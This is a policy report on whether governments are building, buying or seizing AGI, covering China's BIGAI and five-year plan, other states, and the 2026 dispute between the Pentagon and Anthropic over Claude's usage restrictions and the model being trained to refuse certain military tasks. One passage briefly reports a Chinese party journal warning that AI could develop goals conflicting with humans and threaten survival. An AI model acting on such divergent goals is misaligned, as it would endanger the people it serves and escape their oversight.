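The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is the closest thing on the public record to a deliberate AGI project run for a state. It opened in 2020 with support from the city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology, according to Peking University's *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Peking University and Tsinghua University are both partners of the institute. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* describes it as the only Chinese AI laboratory that openly has AGI as its sole mission, and defines AGI as software that emulates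 or exceeds human ability on most cognitive tasks.

The institute's director, Zhu Songchun, worked on computer vision at the University of California, Los Angeles, before returning to China. His best-known project is Tong Tong, a virtual child. In an interview published in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Zhu said his team first put Tong Tong in a small room with toys on a desk, where it learned to pick up, move and stack them. The team then gave it a whole room to walk around in, an apartment with a washing machine, and a family. Later it went to a virtual kindergarten, and then to a town, where it had to deal with many kinds of people to find out who was responsible for something. Each stage requires abilities that the last one did not, so the project has the kind of open-ended goal that this report's first test requires. Zhu already calls Tong Tong the first AGI agent, though few other specialists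 would.

CSET reports that BIGAI has chosen not to build very large language models. Zhu scorns companies that talk about AGI and says most use the term to raise money. If building larger models turns out to be the way to AGI, he may have worked for years on the wrong approach, and China would get AGI from the companies he dismisses. Otherwise, BIGAI could be the rival with different methods that Chessen and Martell worry about.

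Zhu has also urged state bodies to treat AGI like "two bombs, one satellite", China's Cold War campaign to build nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. This would have meant a crash programme, but the leadership did not agree. Zhu runs an AGI institute and would benefit from such a programme, so his proposal is better evidence of his own ambitions than of the government's.

BIGAI easily passes the goal and survival tests, because its stated purpose is AGI and it does not depend on any one military or surveillance use. It also passes the money test, since public backers support an institute with no other mission, though the size of its budget is unclear. The result of the direction test is the least certain. The state helped to found the institute and can presumably change or stop its work, but Zhu seems to have chosen the scientific approach himself, much as American researchers did with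 Licklider's money in the 1960s. Unlike Licklider's office, though, BIGAI's founders told researchers to build a general intelligence.

CSET found that China's top state-funded institutes, not only BIGAI, were exploring embodied routes to AGI, in which AI learns by interacting with real surroundings while also absorbing values the Communist Party has set in advance. Their test bed is Wuhan, where the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a group led by Peking University have been putting such systems into local industry and commerce, so spreading AI through the city's economy is also a way to do AGI research.

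### Half a sentence in the five-year plan

"AI Plus" is the Chinese government's main programme for spreading AI. Officials first announced it in 2024, and in August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a detailed directive with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The target for 2030 is to integrate AI into 90 percent of the economy, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* says the programme is urgent because Beijing will have fewer resources in the coming decades and needs a more efficient economy.

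In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, the Chinese academic Gong Ke pointed out that the directive does not mention AGI. He took this as a sign that the government cared more about adoption, but added that the directive also doesn't mention chips, which nobody doubts Beijing wants.

The next five-year plan, for 2026–2030, does mention general AI. The legislature took up the plan in March 2026. In it, the government promises to "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", as worded in Xinhua's English report *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). The same sentence lists four other kinds of AI, including agents and swarms. A blog post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, complains that AGI gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

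The plan's next sentence, quoted in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, calls for developing general-purpose large models and industry-specific models in parallel. It uses a different Chinese term for the large models than for general AI. If the planners had meant only today's models by general AI, they would have had little reason to use a second term, or to look for a path to models that already exist. This is fairly good evidence that general AI in the plan refers to something not yet built.

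"Explore" is still a cautious verb. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* suggests that Beijing may doubt that scaling up current models is the only way to reach general AI, or may not want to base national strategy on a disputed concept. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), which examined all 30 mentions of AI in the plan, also interprets the wording as cautious and says the government still appears to be concentrating on near-term uses.

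Specialists disagree even about whether this was new. Trivium China calls it the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. But by CSET's reading, the government's 2017 AI plan had already named general AI as a key to dominating the field. The newsletter High Capacity replies that the term came up once in passing, in a line about mathematical models and theories. Heide likewise found that the 2017 plan and its successors rarely mentioned general systems. On that evidence, general AI was a research topic in 2017, and by 2026 the state meant to find a way to achieve it.

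### Is Beijing racing?

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published in October 2025, makes the fullest case that China is pursuing AGI. According to the paper, Beijing sees no conflict between building AGI and spreading AI. Wide use brings in revenue and political support, and research gives China general AI that no foreign supplier can withhold. The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba turn the results into products. Chinese officials call this way of combining ministries, laboratories and companies the "new national system".

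Some of Jamestown's evidence is weaker than it looks. In December 2023, Inner Mongolia held a general AI competition that attracted more than 120 companies. Another, in Anhui province, drew more than 300 teams and offered subsidies to some winners who set up locally. Both competitions were for applications of general AI, so entrants had to use existing technology rather than AGI. Jamestown also cites a ministry's June 2025 order to plan "general large models" for industry, but such models were already on the market. Its account includes a 2018 speech on AI by President Xi Jinping, though it admits that he did not use the term AGI.

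Jamestown's evidence from research programmes is stronger. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre for AGI software in 2024. In April 2025 Shanghai announced an AGI programme with five branches, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. A programme divided into branches of research is harder to explain as a drive to sell chatbots. The five-year plan named general AI in March 2026, as one would expect if Jamestown was right about the trend.

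The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) argues the opposite, that China has put long-term development first while Silicon Valley pursues superintelligence. Xi's remarks at a Politburo session on AI in April 2025 partly support this. He told officials to be "strongly oriented toward applications", according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Jamestown cites the same session because Xi also asked for advances in basic theory and wanted China to "win the advantage" in AI. He seems to have wanted both. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* concludes that the five-year plan prioritises using AI across the economy.

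The sceptics' best evidence is China's official targets. Besides the 90 percent goal, the country's economic planners expect AI-related industries to produce more than 10 trillion yuan a year by 2030. An official manufacturing plan, translated by CSET, sets a target of three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in factories. China could meet all of these targets without AGI, and an official who neglected them to work on AGI would risk his career.

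New guidelines in October 2026 increased that risk. The party and the cabinet warned against "blind investment" and "swarm-like" rushes into new technology, and promised to hold officials accountable for major losses, according to The Business Times' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026). A careful provincial official would now avoid a project as expensive and uncertain as AGI. But in the same guidelines, the party and the cabinet called for breakthroughs in AI theory and promised to use the "new nationwide system", another translation of Jamestown's phrase, to speed up landmark products. The leaders would therefore already have a method for running a crash programme if they decided on one.

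In January 2025, China started a state fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) for early-stage AI projects, according to the South China Morning Post. Its managers can back almost any kind of AI, so the fund doesn't show that the state is paying for AGI in particular.

### The companies and their government want different things

Part of the dispute comes from treating China as a single actor. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic, covers policymakers, laboratories and investors separately. This distinction is useful because a company can try to build AGI while its government mainly wants better factories.

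Brookings argues that most Chinese AI companies talk little about AGI as a turning point in history and compete in other ways. It names two exceptions, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba, who run some of the country's most important AI developers. Wu has said that AGI is a certainty and that the final goal is superintelligence.

In 2026 The Wire China took a different view from its earlier article, arguing that two advanced Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, had surprised people who thought Chinese laboratories weren't aiming for the frontier. Those people had wrongly inferred the companies' aims from the government's interest in everyday uses of AI.

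Chinese companies also talk openly about AI that improves itself. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". He gets the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence.

He also describes a November 2026 article in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, that warned of a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI develops goals that conflict with human expectations and threatens human survival. The analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on such risks in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article contained no call to slow down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than policy. It shows that people close to the leadership have considered AI far more advanced than factory software,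 though a government that feared such AI might have less reason to race towards it.

Some Chinese scientists think the state is doing too little. In August 2026 Tang Jie, a Tsinghua computer scientist who co-founded Zhipu, called general AI the commanding height of future industry and admitted that China was still behind the leaders. According to a summary by Guangming Online, he asked for stronger national policy to link AI companies with the industries that would use their models, and for more support for exploratory research. Like Kahn when he appealed to DARPA in the 1980s, Tang had an interest in the government's response. He would have had less reason to ask if China already had a well-funded national AGI project.

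China's central government wants general AI and has begun to include it in its plans, but it has not published a budget or deadline for reaching it. If it is racing at all, it is racing mostly through companies, as the United States is. Official reticence about AGI is not evidence of a hidden Manhattan Project, though Geopolitechs notes that it has led some foreigners to imagine one.

### Russia, South Korea, Japan, Britain and the European Union

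Russia's 2019 national AI strategy includes "universal (strong)" AI among the aims of basic research. It describes this as AI that could solve varied tasks and adapt to new conditions as people do. But listing a research aim commits a government to little, and the strategy did not set up a laboratory to achieve it.

South Korea's approach is more practical. In 2025 its science ministry chose five company-led teams to build national large models, and it plans to drop the weaker teams after regular reviews. The ministry wants models that come close to the best foreign ones, a target that is easy to test and that a team could meet while remaining well short of AGI. The ministry has also proposed research on AGI by name, which would be closer to a deliberate AGI project if it had its own budget and staff.

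Japan's nearest equivalent to an AGI project is part of its Moonshot research programme, which the Japan Science and Technology Agency is accountable for managing and which has a deadline of 2050. The agency funds work on AI robots that learn for themselves, adapt to their surroundings and act alongside people. A robot could meet this goal without matching people at law or mathematics. The work somewhat resembles the Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, but with more emphasis on physical robots.

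The British government mentioned AGI in its 2021 AI strategy, mainly as a long-term risk. It later created what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests companies' most advanced models and studies how to make them safer. Even if one of those models turned out to be AGI, a company would have built it, not the government.

The European Union uses a phrase similar to the Chinese one. Its AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI" models, which can perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Lawmakers clearly had existing products in mind. In 2025 the European Commission announced plans for "AI gigafactories", large computing centres where companies and researchers could train bigger models. Public money would help pay for the machines, but the users would decide what to train.

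| State | Programme | Goal | Money | Direction | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | BIGAI | Yes | Yes, amount unclear | Probably | Yes |
| China | Beijing's 2023 measures | In part | For chips, data and research | Mostly left to companies | Yes |
| China | Five-year plan, 2026–2030 | In part, to "explore" paths | No known AGI budget | Not specified | Yes |
| Russia | AI strategy of 2019 | In part, as a research aim | No dedicated programme | No | Nothing is being built |
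| South Korea | National large models | No, competitive models | For those models | In part | Yes |
| Japan | Moonshot AI robots | No, capable robots | For robotics research | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | No, testing and safety | For testing | No | Nothing is being built |
| European Union | AI gigafactories | No, shared computing | For computing centres | Left to users | Yes |

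Only BIGAI probably passes all four tests, and it is a research institute, far from the scale of Apollo or the Manhattan Project.

### Counting AGI projects before the boom

In 2017, before most governments took an interest in AGI, the catastrophic-risk researcher Seth Baum tried to find the world's AGI projects. He searched technical surveys, the journal and conferences devoted to AGI, online project lists and the web, and followed up the references he found. He counted 45 projects in 30 countries. Most belonged to companies or universities, and few had military ties that he could identify.

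The European Union funded one of the largest projects on Baum's list, the Human Brain Project, which used computers to model the brain. Its official purpose was neuroscience and medicine, so by this report's tests it was not a deliberate AGI project. Baum could still reasonably include it, because a good enough model of the brain might amount to a general intelligence. The project ended in 2023 without producing one.

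McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72 active projects in 37 countries, a figure that the encyclopedia article *Artificial general intelligence* still cites. The increase may overstate the field's growth, because a second search can also find projects that the first one missed. Both surveys relied on public sources, so neither could detect secret projects.

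BIGAI opened at the end of 2020, probably too late to be counted, and DeepSeek did not exist yet. A count of projects would also be less informative now, because it gives a few academics the same weight as a company that spends billions of dollars on chips. Baum found that few AGI projects had military ties in 2017, and this finding is probably the most outdated. The Pentagon has since used Claude in Maven, and Chinese military units have asked for DeepSeek by name, so a new survey would find armed forces among the customers of leading developers.

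## Would a government build AGI if it could buy or seize it?

A state that wants AGI doesn't have to build it if companies are already trying to. The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was worth $200 million. A crash programme that took the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project did at its peak would cost about $120 billion in a single year, 600 times as much, and the largest technology companies already plan to spend several times that amount. Besides running an open AGI project or a set of weapons and surveillance programmes, a government can therefore wait and buy AGI from a company, which is the cheapest option.

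A government that could buy AGI might still build its own if it wanted guaranteed access or exclusive use. A supplier can refuse to let a government use its model for certain jobs. It also has other customers, so an army that buys the best model gains no lead over anyone else who can buy it.

### Degrees of control

Between buying a finished model and nationalising its developer, a government has several other options.

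| Form of acquisition | What the government gains | What the company still decides | American example in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Use of a finished model | What to build and on what terms to sell it | Agreements with eight companies |
| Early access | Time to examine a model before others get it | Whether to take part | The order of 2 June |
| Binding conditions | A say in how people may use or change a model | What to build next | "Any lawful use" clauses |
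| State direction | Power over what the company builds or releases | Whatever the government leaves to it | Export restrictions on one model, which affected access to it but not its training |
| Nationalisation | Ownership | Nothing, unless the government allows it | Proposals only |

Only state direction and nationalisation could pass the direction test for a deliberate AGI project. Even then, a government might take over a laboratory just to shut it down.

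### What the Pentagon buys

In an AI strategy memo on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend. Basumallik and colleagues, who quote the memo, contrast it with the defence act of the previous month, in which Congress told the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slower adoption against the security risks. A department in this much of a hurry has a strong reason to buy rather than build, because it would probably need years to assemble a laboratory that could match the leading companies.

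In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. The White House did not name the companies. Having several suppliers gives the Pentagon some bargaining power, since it can threaten to replace one with another.

In his national security memorandum of 5 June, Trump told agencies to adopt models from several suppliers and to adapt the best commercial and open-source technology. Basumallik and colleagues add that officials had 120 days to revise their buying procedures to bring in new models quickly. The fact sheet also promises secure computing facilities "to run future AI systems at scale". Running a model takes far less computing power than training a leading one, so these facilities are not evidence that the government intends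 to train its own, though it might later use them for that.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or modify an AI system that troops depend on without prior approval. This would stop a supplier from switching off a model during a war. But it would not enable the Pentagon to modify the model itself, and the Pentagon would still need the company for the next one. It has more independence with an open model, because it can keep its own copy and adapt it.

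### Early access before release

Three days before the memorandum, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and computer security. Its text was almost identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May (Pompilio 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*).

In the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump gave officials 60 days to set up a system with the following steps:

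1. Officials create a classified process for testing how well AI models can attack or defend computer systems.
2. They set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models meet it.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
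4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect essential services.

Developers take part voluntarily, and Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence for new models. The access terms protect the company's intellectual property. In 30 days the NSA could learn what a model can do and perhaps fix some of the security flaws it finds, but it would not learn how to build the next one.

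The threshold depends only on a model's abilities in computer security, so a program that excelled at breaking into networks could qualify even if it were useless at everything else. A model with broad but mediocre abilities might not qualify. The order is therefore a way to learn about one danger early rather than a plan to acquire AGI.

According to Inc. Russia, a business site relaying a report in The Information, the US government also imposed export restrictions on Anthropic in June because it feared vulnerabilities in the company's Fable model. Anthropic then reportedly closed access to the model temporarily. If that second-hand account is right, American officials can keep a model off the market without owning any part of the company, and foreign governments have reason to be wary of relying on American suppliers.

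### How the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. It still prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

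Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over these terms. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* dates the breakdown to September 2025, when they began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. In January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei refused, saying the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

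On 27 February Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk, a label normally applied to companies tied to foreign adversaries. His chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in Pentagon work.

The Pentagon could not stop using Claude immediately. It used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting repeated in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

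Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the appeals court in Washington refused to do the same in April. The appeals judges weighed a limited financial harm to one company against interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. The two courts also differed in their final rulings.

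| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Can openly restricting a product count? | No | Yes |
| Did the Pentagon violate Anthropic's right to free speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | The court set the designation aside | The designation stands, by two votes to one |

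The government told defence contractors to do no business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. Judge Lin described the government's evidence as "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Under her ruling, the Pentagon may stop buying Claude but may not punish the company for refusing its terms (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

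In Washington the dispute was over the meaning of "manipulate". The 2018 law covers the risk that somebody will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought the law concerned what a supplier does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

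Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

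### What a customer can't control

A supplier can limit what a model does through training as well as through a contract. Even if the Pentagon had won every argument about the contract, it could still have received a model that refused some orders. By the time of the Washington ruling, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority relied on the company's role in training, on updates it might send and on past refusals, which Anthropic had since fixed.

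Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon by arguing that a supplier with a say over lawful military uses makes operations uncertain. A commander does need to know before a battle whether the software will work. Amodei replies that Anthropic leaves operational decisions to the military and restricts only broad areas of use. He also argues that today's models aren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which the developer may be able to judge better than the customer. Both concerns are reasonable, but Thayer's is mainly a reason to choose another supplier rather than to blacklist Anthropic.

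The Pentagon and Anthropic describe the restrictions differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. If he was right, they disagreed about much more than surveillance and autonomous weapons. But he was defending the Pentagon's decision, and the court rulings focus on those two narrower restrictions.

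The government responded by turning to other suppliers, rather than seizing Claude or starting a laboratory to replace it. This is some evidence that a state prefers to buy even after a serious quarrel. But the government could switch only because other companies sold comparable models. If one company reached AGI well before the rest, the government would find it harder to replace, and taking control would look much more attractive.

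### How often has Washington controlled a major invention?

Past innovations give a rough estimate of how often the US government ends up in control. The researcher Bill Anderson-Samways compiled a list of important innovations from 1886 to 2023 that might resemble AGI, including the computer and the first synthetic virus. He included technologies used across the economy, ambitious goals that scientists in a serious field had set and reached, and technologies with both civilian and military uses.

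A later analysis of his list counted an innovation as government-controlled if the government could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying it. A joint project with a company could count, but ordinary regulation could not. The analysis gave fractional scores to technologies that had several developers working under different arrangements.

| Innovations | Number | Controlled by the US government | Rate |
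|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| During the world wars and the Cold War | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| In peacetime | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| Cost over $1 billion, scaled to today's economy | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

The analysis then applied the wartime and peacetime rates to AGI. It used forecasts from the website Metaculus to give the next ten years a weight of 56 percent and all later years a weight of 44 percent. If the United States and China spend those ten years in a cold war and 70 percent of later years are peaceful, the estimated chance of government control is 0.56 × 35 + 0.44 × (0.7 × 19 + 0.3 × 35), or about 30 percent. If the next ten years and 80 percent of later years are peaceful, the estimate falls to about 20 percent. Giving each expensive project three times the weight of a cheap one, regardless of war or peace, produces an estimate of about 31 percent.

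Critics questioned the coding. The aeroplane scored zero because the Wright brothers worked independently, although American aircraft makers worked largely for the government in the Second World War. The decoding of the human genome also scored zero, even though the government started and directed the Human Genome Project and paid for most of it. If each counts as one case, recoding both would raise the overall rate from 28 to 35 percent.

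One critic of the analysis argued that AI is already beyond government control by the standard used for the aeroplane, because the inventors of neural networks had little government involvement. The example isn't quite right, since the US Navy funded Frank Rosenblatt's early work on them, but the objection about timing is sound, because control can change hands between the first invention and the version that matters. The analyst replied that nobody knows which stage will be decisive for AGI, so it is reasonable to mix early and late stages.

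The list is also uneven. It has one entry for all of nanotechnology and another for a single method of making a virus infect new hosts, but it omits the gene-editing tool CRISPR. It has so few cases that if one of the three expensive government projects had been done outside government, the rate for expensive projects would be 25 percent, almost the same as for cheap ones.

A more serious problem for this question is that the list leaves out failures, such as Strategic Computing's attempt at machine intelligence, so it can't show how often governments try. The analysis presents 28 percent as a starting point. The list also doesn't reflect the lead that private companies now have, which is a good reason to go lower for a project that the state runs itself.

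The analysis also found that contractors completed only 22 percent of the government-controlled innovations, or 6 percent of the whole list. This less prominent figure may be more useful, because AGI built by a company under government direction would belong to that small group. The figure depends on another debatable choice, which was to count people on the Manhattan Project as government employees, although companies such as DuPont did much of the work. Still, it suggests that when the US government has controlled an innovation, its own employees have usually completed it.

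### Can an army keep its secrets without taking over an industry?

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that the American national security state would take over AGI research between late 2026 and 2028. He expected that a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site and that a trillion-dollar computing cluster would be built in record time. He thought AGI secrets would deserve the same protection as the designs of a bomber or a nuclear submarine.

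Critics of this prediction accept that AI will be powerful and essential to armies, but they compare it to electricity. Every tank factory needs electricity, yet the government never started a Manhattan Project for it. The government buys power from the same companies as everyone else and protects the last few steps of making a weapon. Steel, explosives and computers mostly followed the same pattern. On this view, nuclear weapons are the exception because the government oversees so much of their production and is the only customer.

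An army could treat a general model in the same way. It would buy the model that everybody else uses and add secret maps, intelligence and plans on its own network. A spy who stole the commercial model would get none of those additions. The Pentagon's agreements for classified networks and Maven, which connected a public model to military data, both fit this account well.

Supporters of Aschenbrenner's view reply that the additions are easier to build than the model. A few engineers can build good software around a model in a few months, whereas training the model takes a huge cluster of chips. Anyone who stole a finished AGI would skip the most expensive step, so the government would want to guard the model itself. The electricity comparison also fails if AGI can do nearly everything by itself, since an enemy would then need few secret additions to make it dangerous.

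Before any formal takeover, security officials could visit the leading laboratories and ask to follow their progress, while mentioning the laws on exporting military technology. If AGI seemed close, they could ask for more. States have reacted strongly to new weapons before, though not always successfully. The United States and the Soviet Union slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by treaty, but American attempts to control strong encryption failed.

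Whether a government seizes AGI depends as much on timing as on motive. If AI could do most office jobs several years before it could do AI research, governments would see its power while they still had time to take control of the chips. If the two abilities arrived together, other developers might catch up within a year or so, and seizing one laboratory would achieve little.

Events in 2026 partly support both sides. In May Michael called Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws, "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The June order then gave the NSA its role in testing such models. The security services stepped in when a dangerous ability appeared, well before anyone agreed that AGI had arrived. But they asked for access and left the company in charge of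 the work, rather than moving it to a secure site like the one Aschenbrenner describes. They might act differently with AGI.

### Shares or seizure?

The Trump administration has shown more interest in owning shares than in running laboratories. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. In June 2026 Trump said the government might also take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted the leading AI companies to give the public 5 percent each. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* describes the purpose as sharing AI's financial gains.

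By 1 December Trump was also considering a stake in Nvidia. He had not raised the idea with the company, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that Nvidia didn't need government help, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026).

A government with a 5 percent stake in an AI company couldn't normally tell it what to train. The government would earn money if the company did well, which might make officials reluctant to restrict it. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company. A stake that size could give the government real influence, but only if it came with votes and the government used them.

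In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for full nationalisation. He argues that a few untrustworthy billionaires control a technology as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction, and that taking it from them is a question of sovereignty. He points out that some of the industry's researchers see a serious chance that AI will kill everyone, yet continue to build it. He also thinks the companies have inflated a financial bubble, so he opposes paying them the kind of compensation that France paid when it nationalised industries in the 1980s.

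Compensation would be expensive. In November Anthropic went public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. Buying the whole company at that price would cost about 16 times as much as a year of the crash programme described above, and Anthropic is only one of several leading developers.

Taking the companies for nothing would be cheaper but probably illegal. The US Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property. Ackerman suggests using the Defense Production Act, but its priority ratings only put the government's orders ahead of other customers'. A president also cannot seize an industry just by claiming an emergency. Harry Truman tried this with the steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court stopped him because Congress had not given him the power.

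In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects both outright government ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalisation, and equity stakes or profit-sharing, which he calls "soft" nationalisation. He argues that under either, officials would end up choosing which companies deserve support, which technical approaches to develop and which uses are acceptable. Competition tests many approaches at once, and a government that had put its money into one would be slow to admit that the approach had failed. He prefers to deal with AI's effects through broad taxes and general regulation.

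This argument is strong against a single national laboratory, which could bet on the wrong method, as the state-funded programmes of the 1980s mostly did. It is weaker against a small passive government stake in a company, because the company's engineers could still choose their own methods. Thierer's argument is also weaker against Ackerman's main fear, because competition may push companies to release dangerous models sooner.

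Ackerman wants public ownership to give the people control of AI, but in 2026 a nationalised Claude would have belonged to the administration that had just tried to remove Anthropic's restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Public ownership would have ended the dispute by giving the Pentagon what it wanted. A law could put an independent board in charge instead, though a president who saw AGI as a military asset would have good reason to resist one.

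A government that took over an AI laboratory would also need its staff. It could seize the chips and files, but researchers could resign, and some might do so rather than work for the Pentagon. If enough of them left, the government would own a model that became outdated, and it would have AGI only if the company had already built it.

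## Could a government justify AGI as an end in itself?

A government that decided to build AGI itself, rather than buy or seize it, would have to explain to its finance ministry and legislature what the money was for. Supporters of such a project usually offer one or more of five reasons: a lasting military advantage, economic growth, prestige, insurance against a surprise breakthrough by a rival, and safer development under one public body. In all five, AGI is a means to something else rather than an end in itself.

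A few people value AGI for its own sake. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued that people should welcome more intelligent machines as their successors. That view could justify building them even if humans gained nothing, but ministers answer to human voters. Some of the industry's leaders also reject it. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to Common Dreams. One could also defend AGI as pure knowledge, as Robert Wilson defended his accelerator. But Congress cancelled the far more expensive collider in Texas, so governments probably wouldn't fund AGI for knowledge alone.

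### A lasting military advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the fullest military case for AGI in *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essays in which he predicted a government takeover of AGI research. He argues that once AI can do AI research, a developer could run millions of copies and fit perhaps a decade of progress into a year. The resulting superintelligence could speed up weapons research in the same way, so a lead of a year or two in AI would become a lead of decades in military technology. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with better sensors and guided weapons quickly defeated Iraq's large army and lost few soldiers. He thinks such a lead might even defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by exposing the submarines that carry missiles.

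The political scientist James Fearon rejects that last claim in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. To attack a nuclear-armed rival safely, a state would have to destroy nearly all the rival's weapons at once or intercept whatever survived. Nobody could test either plan in realistic conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect their controls from outside networks or find other ways to deliver them. Fearon concludes that even a state with a huge lead in wealth and conventional weapons could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

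If Fearon is right, AGI would not let the United States dictate terms to China. It could still help in a war against a country without nuclear weapons, or in a clash at sea that neither side wanted to escalate. These benefits are smaller than the permanent dominance that would justify a crash programme.

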